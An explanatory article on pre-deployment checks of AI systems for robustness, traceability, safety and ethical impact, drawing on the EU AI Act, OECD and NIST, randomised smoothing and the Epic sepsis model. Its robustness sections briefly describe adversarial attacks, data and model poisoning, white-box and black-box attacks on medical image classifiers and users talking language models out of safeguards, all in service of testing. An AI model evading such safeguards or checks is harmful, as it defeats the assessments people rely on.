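# Checking AI systems for robustness, traceability, safety and ethical impact before deployment

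## What is checked, and when

Checking an AI system before deployment means gathering evidence about it and making the decision to use it depend on that evidence. Four properties recur in the laws, standards and ethics guidelines that call for such checks. Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct, from records, how the system was built and how it produced a given output. Safety concerns danger to life, health, property and the environment. Ethical impact is the system's effect on people's rights, privacy and chance of fair treatment. Regulators have long demanded proof in advance for aircraft, medicines and lifts. They began to do so for AI more recently, and the approach is harder to apply to AI, partly because people disagree about what should be inspected.

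### The model and the system

A check can examine a model or an AI system. A model is the mathematical object that comes out of training. In a neural network, the kind of AI behind most current products, it consists of an architecture (the fixed pattern of calculations) and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Few people use a model on its own. Developers wrap it in software that takes in questions or images and returns answers, add filters and instructions, and perhaps connect a database. The result is an AI system. OpenAI's chat service ChatGPT, for example, was a system built on the model GPT-3.5. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes roughly this division, after a review of academic and regulatory documents that found 83 definitions of "system" and related terms and 43 of "model". The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial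 intelligence, makes a similar distinction. Under recital 97, a model becomes a system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

Faults can lie in the model or in the system built around it, as two cases in Sun and colleagues show. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components they had added drew out the behaviour. An inspection of the model alone would have missed this fault. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5. OpenAI got the service restored by adding disclosures to the system, but the data may have stayed embedded in the model, where an inspection of the service alone could have missed it.

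Under the Act, an AI system must infer from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. One example in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) is a spam filter, which developers train on emails that people have labelled. It then sorts new emails by the patterns it found. The Act does not cover ordinary software that only executes rules people wrote out in full.

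The people around the software also matter. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, describes every property of a trustworthy system as partly social. For example, a tool that is safe when a nurse questions its output can be dangerous if another nurse does not.

### From design to withdrawal

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), non-binding principles from an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, divides the life of an AI system into design, data collection, model building, testing, deployment, operation and retirement. In practice, these phases overlap and repeat. A case from Ferrario's *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) illustrates them. In it, a company builds a system that sorts patients arriving at a hospital emergency department into high and low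 priority.

At the design stage, the company settles the system's intended purpose, which covers its use, setting and conditions. This is wider than the system's objective, which might be to predict priority accurately so that emergency department staff can fulfil the purpose of deciding whom to treat first. In training, developers fit the model's parameters to data, here the records of past patients. In testing, they try the system on records it has not seen, and later perhaps on real arrivals. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions, where patients are already exposed to the system.

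The organization that builds an AI system is often its first user. A bank, for example, may build a credit-scoring system for its own loan officers and never sell it. Under Article 3 of the Act, "putting into service" includes a provider's own use, so a system can count as deployed without an outside customer.

Ferrario's company sells licences to twelve healthcare institutions. In legal terms, the company is the provider, the party that develops a system (or has one developed) and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. Each institution is a deployer, a party that uses the system under its own authority. The bank is both provider and deployer. A person who uses a chatbot only for non-professional purposes is neither.

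A respiratory disease then breaks out and hits older patients hardest, so incoming patients no longer resemble those in the system's data. The provider retrains the model every night for about a month, adds constraints to reduce disparities between age groups, and adds a new kind of explanation to the output. Hospital engineers also make changes without the provider's direct oversight. The provider insists that this is still the system that passed the tests, but many clinicians disagree. Under the Act, a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the legal requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change makes the system legally new, so it needs a new assessment. Ferrario's analysis favours the clinicians' view, unless the provider had planned for the changes in advance.

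A system can also be withdrawn or recalled early. Withdrawal keeps it from reaching more users. Recall goes further by taking it back from deployers who already have it or disabling it.

### Before harm and after it

A manufacturer may sell a new type of car in Europe only after an approval authority is satisfied, from tests on sample vehicles, that the car's brakes, lights and crash protection meet the rules. This type approval is an ex ante check, an assessment made before deployment on which permission, or the decision to deploy, depends. If the brakes of an approved car later fail and the driver is hurt, the driver can sue. The lawsuit is an ex post remedy, a response after harm, as are fines, recalls and bans.

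The AI Act contains both ex ante and ex post controls. Its main ex ante instrument is the conformity assessment, in which the provider or an outside body establishes that a system meets the legal requirements. After deployment, authorities can order a system off the market, and people affected by it can complain to them. Article 99 sets fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices. Post-market monitoring falls between the two, since the provider has to keep collecting information from the system's use in the hope of catching a fault before it does much damage.

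What an assessor does in an ex ante check depends on which of two questions is on the table. Verification asks whether the builders met the specification. Validation asks whether the system does what its users need, or in the wording NIST takes from an international standard, whether the "requirements for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled". The emergency department shows how a system can pass one and fail the other. According to the provider, accuracy held steady through all the updates, so a test against an accuracy target would have raised no alarm. Meanwhile clinicians noticed that the new explanations had become circular and were no help in talking to patients' families. (Confusingly, "validation data" means something else, both in machine learning and in the Act: data that developers use to evaluate and tune a system during its development. The data for an independent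 evaluation before release is "testing data".)

Much of the evidence comes from checks that do not involve running the system. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) distinguishes tests, which observe behaviour under set conditions, from controls, which concern how an organisation builds and runs the system. Exposing the system to extreme loads is a test. Controls include confirming that a human operator can take over at any moment and ensuring that nobody can alter the logs undetected. Both tests and controls can apply to the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the finished product. A provider with excellent test scores and no controls has shown how the system behaved when tested, but little about who would notice if that behaviour changed.

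### Where the requirements come from

The list of properties is older than the law. On 8 April 2019 an expert group convened by the European Commission presented guidelines under which trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page sets out the group's seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and keep control of the system
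- technical robustness and safety: it resists attack, gives accurate and repeatable results, and has a fallback for when it fails
- privacy and data governance: its makers protect personal data and look after the quality of what they feed it
- transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI, and can trace and understand its decisions
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: it avoids unfair bias and works for people with disabilities
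- societal and environmental well-being: it benefits people, later generations among them, and spares the environment
- accountability: auditors can examine it, and those it harms can obtain redress

A checklist for self-assessment followed in July 2020. Using it was voluntary.

The OECD adopted its principles six weeks after the guidelines appeared. Under these principles, AI systems should function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, without unreasonable safety risks. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) came next, and all 193 member states adopted it, according to UNESCO New Zealand. Its first area for policy action is ethical impact assessment, a structured advance study of whom a system will affect and how. None of these documents could keep a product off the market. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to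 Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators elsewhere mostly produced guidelines and recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules.

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act make much of the expert group's list a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. In order, they cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider must show that a system meets these requirements before marketing it. However, a July 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed these duties after technical standards and national authorities fell behind schedule.

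| Property | Expert group (2019) | OECD principles | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Technical robustness and safety | 1.4, robustness, security and safety | Article 15 |
| Traceability | Transparency | 1.5, accountability | Articles 11 and 12 |
| Safety | Technical robustness and safety | 1.4, robustness, security and safety | Article 9 |
| Ethical impact | Mainly oversight, privacy, fairness and well-being | Mainly 1.1 and 1.2, on well-being and human rights | Parts of Articles 9, 10 and 14 |

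The expert group classed traceability under transparency. The OECD first treated it as a means of keeping systems robust and safe, then moved it to accountability in 2024. Ethical impact was carried over into law least fully. Articles 9 to 15 have no counterpart to the requirement of societal and environmental well-being, and a recital only encourages providers to adopt such extra requirements voluntarily.

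### Which systems face the checks

The Act requires these checks for only some AI systems. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes four categories. Systems of unacceptable risk are illegal. They include social scoring, the indiscriminate scraping of faces for recognition databases and, added by the 2026 amendment, systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent. High-risk systems may be sold, subject to Articles 9 to 15. Some are high-risk because they are products that EU law already regulates, such as machinery and medical devices, or safety components of them. Others are high-risk because of their use, for instance in grading exams, sifting CVs, scoring credit or assessing asylum seekers. Limited-risk systems carry disclosure duties, so a chatbot's users must be told that they are talking to a machine unless that is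 obvious. All other systems, including spam filters and video games, are minimal-risk and face no new obligations. The category depends mostly on intended purpose, so one language model can power both a video game character and a high-risk recruitment tool. General-purpose models themselves come under separate rules.

Providers of high-risk systems must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Teichmann points out that this is difficult because the Act treats discrimination and loss of privacy as risks alongside physical injury, yet gives no numerical threshold for how much of either is acceptable. Someone has to judge what is acceptable, and they cannot do so from a test result alone.

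A CV-sifting system also shows that evidence for one of the four properties is not evidence for the others, so no single test is enough. Suppose the system is robust in that it ranks an applicant the same way whether the CV is a clean file or a crooked scan, with or without typing errors. If it keeps no record of which version of the model produced which ranking, it is untraceable, and a rejected applicant who asks what happened will get no reliable answer. It is safe by NIST's definition because it endangers nobody's life, health or property. It may still consistently rank women below equally qualified men. The properties do affect one another. The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* page gives the example of a connected car, in which a digital security failure can become a safety failure.

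No provider can run every conceivable check before release. Checks for faults that could cause lasting harm must come first, before anyone depends on the system. A biased ranking that has already kept thousands of people from getting a job interview is hard to put right, and an injury may be impossible to undo. Less serious faults, such as a clumsy menu, can wait for the next update.

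## Robustness when conditions change

An assessor can test a claim that an AI system is robust only if the claim specifies four things: the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions, and how far the behaviour may slip before the system counts as having failed. For example, a testable claim about software that reads X-rays might be that version 3 will still find at least 90% of tuberculosis cases when the images come from a make of scanner that was absent from its training data.

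In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) treat an audit as a judgement on whether the evidence supports a robustness claim for a particular system under particular conditions. They insist on specifying the conditions because evidence about one kind of change does not carry over to another. For example, an image classifier may stay accurate when random speckle is added to images but become inaccurate when the scene is foggy.

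A definition of robustness is of little use unless it specifies the conditions under which a system must perform. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) report in *Lost in Vagueness* that the only international robustness standard Europe had adopted by then defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. No system can meet that definition. Every image classifier, for example, fails when the lens cap is on. A weaker definition requires that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output, but it doesn't specify how small or which output.

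The choice of which behaviour to test also matters. A filter that picks videos for children should let nothing harmful through, even if it also blocks many harmless ones. A shop may accept false alarms from its theft detector as long as few thieves get past. When conditions change, either system's overall accuracy could hold steady while the more serious kind of error becomes more common, and a test that tracks only accuracy would miss this.

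Owotogbe and colleagues tried to establish what else a robustness audit needs. They screened 2,890 publications, kept 74, and drew 43 requirements from them, such as stating what the auditor could not inspect. In July and August 2026 they invited 1,720 practitioners to rate the requirements and got usable answers from 128, who agreed or strongly agreed in 81% of their ratings. Two respondents pointed out that no requirement dealt with models, data and services from other companies, so the researchers added one as the 44th.

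The respondents' agreement is weak evidence for the list, because few people would object to checking data for errors. In addition, 57% of the respondents were between 18 and 24, and 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness. Nobody has yet tried the list in a real audit. The written comments are more useful. One respondent warned against "a conflation of auditing with engineering". Even if a provider has trained a model to resist attack, someone still has to test whether it does.

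### Accident and attack

Some changes in conditions occur naturally, as when lenses get dirty, sensors age or people misspell words. The most important natural change is distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was developed on and the data it receives in use. The outbreak that filled Ferrario's emergency department with older patients caused a distribution shift. Other changes come from an adversary who alters the input to make the system err.

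Random noise and deliberate attacks need different tests, because an attacker searches for an alteration that will make the system fail. A classifier can correctly label nearly every image with random noise and still be fooled by a competent attacker. How much this vulnerability matters depends on how the system is used. Tamponi and colleagues contrast self-driving cars, which need protection against attack, with an epidemiologist's model of how a virus spreads, where attack may not be a concern.

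Article 15 of the AI Act covers robustness and cybersecurity separately. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, take "robustness" to cover unintentional causes and "cybersecurity" to cover intentional ones. The wording on the European Commission's *Article 15* page fits this reading. Paragraph 4 deals with errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when the system interacts with people or other systems, and mentions backups and fail-safe plans as remedies. It also covers systems that keep learning after release, whose biased outputs can be fed back to them as input. Paragraph 5 deals with outsiders who exploit weaknesses. They may tamper with training data (data poisoning) or pretrained components (model poisoning), or give the model inputs designed to make it err (adversarial examples).

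The word "robustness" is not used consistently, however. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, applies the term in Article 15 to systems that withstand deliberate attempts to bypass their safeguards. Computer scientists also use "adversarial robustness" for what the Act treats as cybersecurity. An assessor who reads "robustness: passed" in a report needs to find out whether the testers looked at changed conditions or deliberate attacks.

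### A legal duty without a number

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical threshold for robustness to either errors or attacks. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and paragraph 2 tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte and colleagues point out that paragraph 4 uses a different standard, requiring systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Taken literally, this leaves very little room to weigh robustness against accuracy or cost, which "appropriate" allows. The duty is looser for attacks, where technical measures need only suit the circumstances and the risks, and Nolte and colleagues explain why complete resistance can't be expected.

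Providers face trade-offs between accuracy and resistance to attack. Batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales the numbers passing between the layers of a neural network, improves accuracy, but Tamponi and colleagues note that it also makes some models easier to attack.

The provider has to choose the threshold, and the assessor has to judge both that choice and the test result. The sensible order is to measure performance in ordinary conditions, then decide how large a drop is tolerable given how much harm an error could do, before running the robustness tests. A provider that sets the threshold after seeing the results can pass almost any system. Two honest assessors may also disagree about whether the same drop in accuracy is acceptable, and the article contains no criterion for settling the disagreement. A provider that misjudges what is acceptable risks a fine of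 up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

European technical standards could supply some of the missing detail. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that the planned standards will, because those standards aim to cover all kinds of AI at once and deal almost exclusively with neural networks. They propose keeping the general standards for shared terms and principles and putting sector-specific ones beneath them, with a collection of recommended tests that providers can add to. This seems right insofar as tolerable error rates in medical imaging have little to do with those in exam grading. But it would also require many more standards from bodies that have already missed their deadlines for the general ones.

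### What the tests involve

The simplest test is to damage the input. Testers add noise, blur or artificial fog at a stated severity to images that the model classifies well, and measure how far accuracy drops. With text, they introduce typing errors, substitute words or change the style of whole sentences. In a variant called metamorphic testing, they change the input in a way that should not affect the output, such as tilting the scan of a CV, and look for cases where the output changes. These tests are inexpensive and easy to repeat, but they cover only the kinds of damage that testers think of beforehand.

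Distribution shift is harder to imitate, so a better test uses data from somewhere else. Tamponi and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained a neural network to spot signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China. The researchers tested it on other images from Shenzhen and then on an American collection, in which patients also had other lung abnormalities. Testing on the Shenzhen images alone would have shown only how the network performs there. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

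A second study tested whether tampering could fool a similar network that detects kidney cancer on tissue slides. The researchers ran six kinds of attack at three strengths each and counted how often the network gave 450 image tiles the wrong label. In white-box attacks, the attacker can see inside the network, calculate which way to change each pixel to increase the error, and then change all of them slightly. In black-box attacks, the attacker can only submit images and see the network's answers. Assumptions like these about the attacker make up the threat model, and the results hold only under that model. Testing a network only against weak attacks may make it look much more robust than it is.

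Both studies concern neural networks that read medical images, but they share almost no tests. An assessor who ran the tuberculosis study's checks on the kidney network would have missed what the kidney researchers were worried about.

All these methods examine the model, but a system can also fail because a database it relies on stops responding. Buscemi and colleagues therefore include fault injection among the checks they derive from Article 15. In fault injection, engineers deliberately break a component under realistic conditions and check whether the rest of the system keeps working.

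### A guarantee worked through

Tests can reveal failures, but passing them does not rule failures out, and rare failures take many trials to find. For some models, it is possible to go further and prove that no input change below a certain size will alter the answer. Randomised smoothing is one way to do this. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the guarantee that most later work uses in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

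Take an image and an ordinary classifier. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Run the classifier on all the copies and return the label that comes up most often. This voting procedure is a new classifier, the smoothed one, and the guarantee applies only to it. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every altered image that lies closer to the original than the certified radius

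R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. For p = 0.9 that point is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel value.

The reasoning behind the formula is geometric. Moving the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it, and some copies land where the ordinary classifier gives another label. In the worst arrangement of labels, the winner's share drops from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ turns a point on the curve back into an area. With the numbers above, a move of 0.3 cuts the winner's share from 90% to about 75%. A move of 0.64 cuts it to 50%, at which point the winner can lose its majority. The full theorem also uses the runner-up's share, while the shorter formula assumes that the runner-up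 gets all the remaining votes, as *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) explains. Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

p is unknown because no one can run the classifier on every possible noisy copy. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) calls this the main challenge in computing the radius. Assessors estimate p from a sample and use a cautious lower figure. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the winning label, an assessor who wants 99.9% confidence can conclude only that p is at least about 0.87, and the radius shrinks to 0.56. If the cautious figure falls below one half, the procedure abstains and certifies nothing, as *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes.

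Unlike the result of an attack test, the guarantee holds within its radius against every attacker, including one who knows everything about the model or uses a method not yet invented. The technique also works on large networks. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), it made certification possible for models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, when other methods could not certify them.

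But a radius of 0.64 is small. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values between 0 and 1, an attacker who stays within the radius can change a single value by almost two-thirds of its range, or all 150,528 values by less than half a step each on the usual 256-step brightness scale. Adding 1% of the range to every value, which few people would notice, already gives a distance of nearly 4. Tilting a scan or using a different make of scanner can easily produce a larger distance. A developer can widen the radius by raising σ, but noisier copies are harder to classify, so p tends to fall.

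The guarantee also does not make the answer correct. A smoothed classifier that mistakes a tumour for healthy tissue will repeat the mistake throughout the certified radius. Each certificate also covers only one image. An assessor can report the share of test images for which the answer was both correct and certified, but cannot certify answers for images from future patients in advance.

### Language models and bought-in parts

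Randomised smoothing in this form does not suit text. Pixel values can change by a tiny amount, but inserting a single "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, and someone attacking a chatbot can write anything. Testers therefore have to rely more on attack testing. For language models that answer medical questions, Tamponi and colleagues mention MedFuzz, an attack that introduces misleading patient characteristics. The model passes if it still answers correctly. Some of the system's own users also try to talk the model out of its safeguards. Testers can count how often each kind of attack succeeds, but a low count covers only the attacks they tried, and an attacker can try others.

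Many providers also build on a language model that belongs to another company. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a bank's software and compliance teams on the case of a recruitment system that uses such a model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. Under the Act, the provider of the recruitment system is responsible for its compliance, but may lack the evidence it needs if the model's maker keeps the model's workings secret. In that case, the provider can submit thousands of altered CVs and see how the rankings change, but it cannot run a white-box attack, which requires access to the model's internals. The 44th requirement in Owotogbe and colleagues' list, which applies here, is for the auditor to identify outside components, consider what happens if they fail or change, and state how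 limited access to them weakens the conclusion.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic had built and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

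Three years later, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined the model's performance across 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's medical centre in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than the figure Epic had reported. According to the NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis (67%), although it sent out alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. On those figures, only about one in eight of the hospitalisations it flagged involved sepsis.

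Part of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but considered this definition imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so some of its correct alerts could have been for patients whom doctors were already treating. More data of the same kind would not have fixed either problem.

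Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, addresses the earlier criticisms and lets each hospital tune the model to data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned the model. The second version performed better than the first at all four.

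Performance still varied considerably between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. At Emory's setting, Michigan would have missed many more cases. The model did worse at the two large specialist centres, where patients tend to have more complex conditions and more of them develop sepsis after they arrive. The results exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis within their first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

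Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show how much an evaluation depends on which behaviour testers choose to measure. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Most researchers take the highest score from a hospital stay and ask whether it separates patients who get sepsis from those who do not. Tuttle and colleagues did this for 31,951 stays at the Tufts hospitals near Boston. They then assessed the predictions hour by hour, which is closer to what a doctor on the ward faces.

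| Study | Version | What the researchers scored | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues | First | Whole stay | 0.63 |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | First | Whole stay | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | Second, tuned | Whole stay | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | Second, tuned | Each prediction, 12 hours ahead | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Second, untuned | Whole stay | 0.86 |
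| Tuttle and colleagues | Second, untuned | Hourly predictions, 8 hours ahead | 0.62 |

At Tufts, the hourly method also gave about 24 false alerts for every true one. Many hospitals mute further alerts for some hours after one goes off. When the researchers simulated this muting, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because an early false alert mutes a later true one. The four-system study found a smaller drop between the two ways of scoring, and the lack of local tuning may explain part of the difference.

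The Tufts hospitals were running the model in silent mode at the time, so it scored real patients but the clinical teams never saw the scores. Any hospital can test the model this way on its own patients before switching on the alerts, without misleading anyone. Wong, Currey and colleagues wanted to compare both versions silently at their four health systems, but could not because the hospitals already depended on the alerts to care for patients. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

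## Traceability of systems and decisions

To find out why Epic's sepsis model missed a patient, a hospital needs to know which version was running, which blood results the model had received and what score the hospital had set to trigger an alert. If nobody recorded these facts, later testing cannot recover them. Traceability covers three kinds of record, which are used to answer different questions.

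### Requirements, origins and outputs

Requirement tracing links each thing a system must do to the design choice meant to achieve it and the test that checks it. Buscemi and colleagues applied this to the AI Act. They sorted its duties under eleven headings, split each heading into smaller requirements and attached checks to them, citing the standard, manual or study each check came from. Such links let an assessor spot a requirement that has no test, which is easy to overlook among many good results.

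Provenance tracing follows data, model versions and bought-in parts back to where they came from. Output tracing reconstructs how one particular result came about, using logs, the records that a system writes automatically as it runs. For the CV-sifting system, entries might look like these invented ones:

| What the record traces | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Requirement 14: a crooked scan must not change the ranking. Design choice: software straightens each page. Test 31, version 2.3: ranking unchanged for 496 of 500 CVs. |
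| Provenance | Version 2.3, trained on 12 February, run 0417. Data: applications to two banks, 2019 to 2024. Language model from an outside supplier, January release. |
| Output | 14 May, 10:42:07. Application 88213, warehouse manager. Version 2.3. Score 0.41, rank 212 of 260. Recruiter confirmed rejection at 11:15. |

The records are most useful in combination. Suppose applicant 88213, who applied for a job outside banking, complains in July. The log gives the score and the system version. The provenance record shows that this version was trained only on applications to banks, and the requirement records contain no test on any other kind of job. Together, the records show that the complaint is serious.

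### Explanations and publicity

A log can show what a system did without showing why. The entry above contains a score of 0.41 but no reason for it. Explainability, the ability to give reasons for an output, depends on the kind of model. Some older CV sifters add up weighted keywords, a method that Punzi and colleagues call comparatively transparent, and a recruiter can see which words were missing. A large language model that scores the same CV provides no such list, though its log entry could look identical. Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a log can keep that text, but the text is also an output and may not match what determined the score.

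Good logs make a decision easier to explain. If they include the exact CV and system version, an engineer can change one line of the CV at a time and see how the score changes.

A provider can keep excellent records without being transparent, because transparency depends on who can see them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores the developers of large general-purpose models on how much they disclose publicly. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and what happens once people use the models. The 2025 edition added questions and companies, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the same firms became more secretive. A low score also doesn't show that a company lacks records.

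### What the AI Act asks for

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and to keep it up to date. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, which include the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin, selection and labelling of the training data, any pretrained models from other companies, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. A July 2026 amendment lets smaller firms supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept.

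Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release and supervise it in use. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, the requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk as products or parts of products.

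For most systems, the article does not specify what a log entry must contain. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. Its logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. If the police stopped a man because of a false match, he could use such a log to reconstruct what went wrong. The required entries are much less useful for investigating why the system failed to recognise someone, because they do not include input that produced no match.

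Providers must keep documents much longer than logs. Under Article 18, they must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* page, a law firm's copy of the text, also lists the quality management documents, the decisions of outside assessors and the declaration of conformity. Providers must keep logs for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* page adds that the period must suit the system's intended purpose, so it may have to be longer, and that other laws, especially on data protection, can change it. Deployers must also keep logs for at least six months under Article 26(6), according to aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers. An authority that investigates the CV sifter after three years could therefore find the provider's test documentation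 but no logs of how the system handled applicant 88213.

### Tools for keeping records

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru and colleagues, 2018) proposed a standard form for describing data, modelled on the sheets of characteristics and test results that come with electronic components. A datasheet states who collected the data and why, what it contains, how people labelled it and which uses would be unsuitable. Annex IV now uses the word "datasheet" too. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2019) proposed a similar short description for trained models. A model card gives the intended use and reports performance separately for different groups of people, so that a good average cannot hide a bad result for one group.

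A bill of materials for AI lists the datasets, pretrained models and software libraries in a system, with their versions and suppliers. It is mainly useful when someone finds a fault in one of these parts. If a dataset turns out to contain stolen medical records, for example, a company that keeps these lists can quickly find every product that used it. But the lists have to be correct, and people forget to update them. The aai-institute guide recommends software that automatically assigns an identifier to each dataset and training run, so that engineers can later reconstruct how they produced a model.

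Event recorders capture what a system did around an incident. A car's recorder continually overwrites a short stretch of data and saves it when an event such as an airbag deployment triggers it. Standards bodies have been drafting common logging rules for AI systems in general, in ISO/IEC 24970 internationally and prEN 18229-1 in Europe. Without such standards, each provider must decide for itself which events are "relevant" under Article 12.

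A log is weak evidence if its owner can edit it undetected. Storing a short digital fingerprint with each entry, computed from that entry and the previous fingerprint, can expose such edits. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do the later ones. An owner who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the latest fingerprint should regularly go to an outside party. Even then, the owner can delete the log, leaving others with proof that it existed but no record of its contents.

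### Agents that call other systems

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, often by calling other software, including other AI systems. Suppose a recruitment agent asks an outside service to confirm a candidate's degree. The service confuses her with someone of the same name and reports that she has no degree, so the agent drops her from the shortlist. The agent's log records the call, the answer and the rejection, but nothing that reveals the mistake. Any evidence of it is in the other company's records, which that company may have deleted. Article 19 of the EU AI Act does not oblige the agent's provider to keep those records, because it covers only logs under the provider's control.

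Engineers who run large web services have a partial solution for tracing a task across several systems. The first system creates an identifier for the task and passes it along with every call, and each system writes the identifier in its own log. Investigators can then collect the matching entries and put them in order. This works only if every company involved records the identifier, keeps its logs long enough and agrees to hand them over.

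Even a complete log of calls can leave out who was supposed to be in charge. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough when people and AI share the work. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. The recruiter in the example may have assumed that the agent flagged doubtful cases, while the agent's developers assumed that the recruiter would check every rejection, and a log of tool calls would not reveal this misunderstanding.

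### Why the records have to come first

A person seeking compensation, or an authority that wants to impose a fine, has to establish what the system did. After a mechanical fault, an engineer may be able to do this from the wreckage, for example by finding a cracked brake pipe months later. But a computer soon overwrites the input and intermediate results of a software decision in its memory, so they are lost unless the system saves them.

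Running the system again is a poor substitute for a record of the original decision. A rerun requires the exact input, settings and model version, which are available only if someone kept them. In Ferrario's emergency department, where the model was retrained every night, a rerun a week later would have tested a different model. Many language models also generate text partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer the second time.

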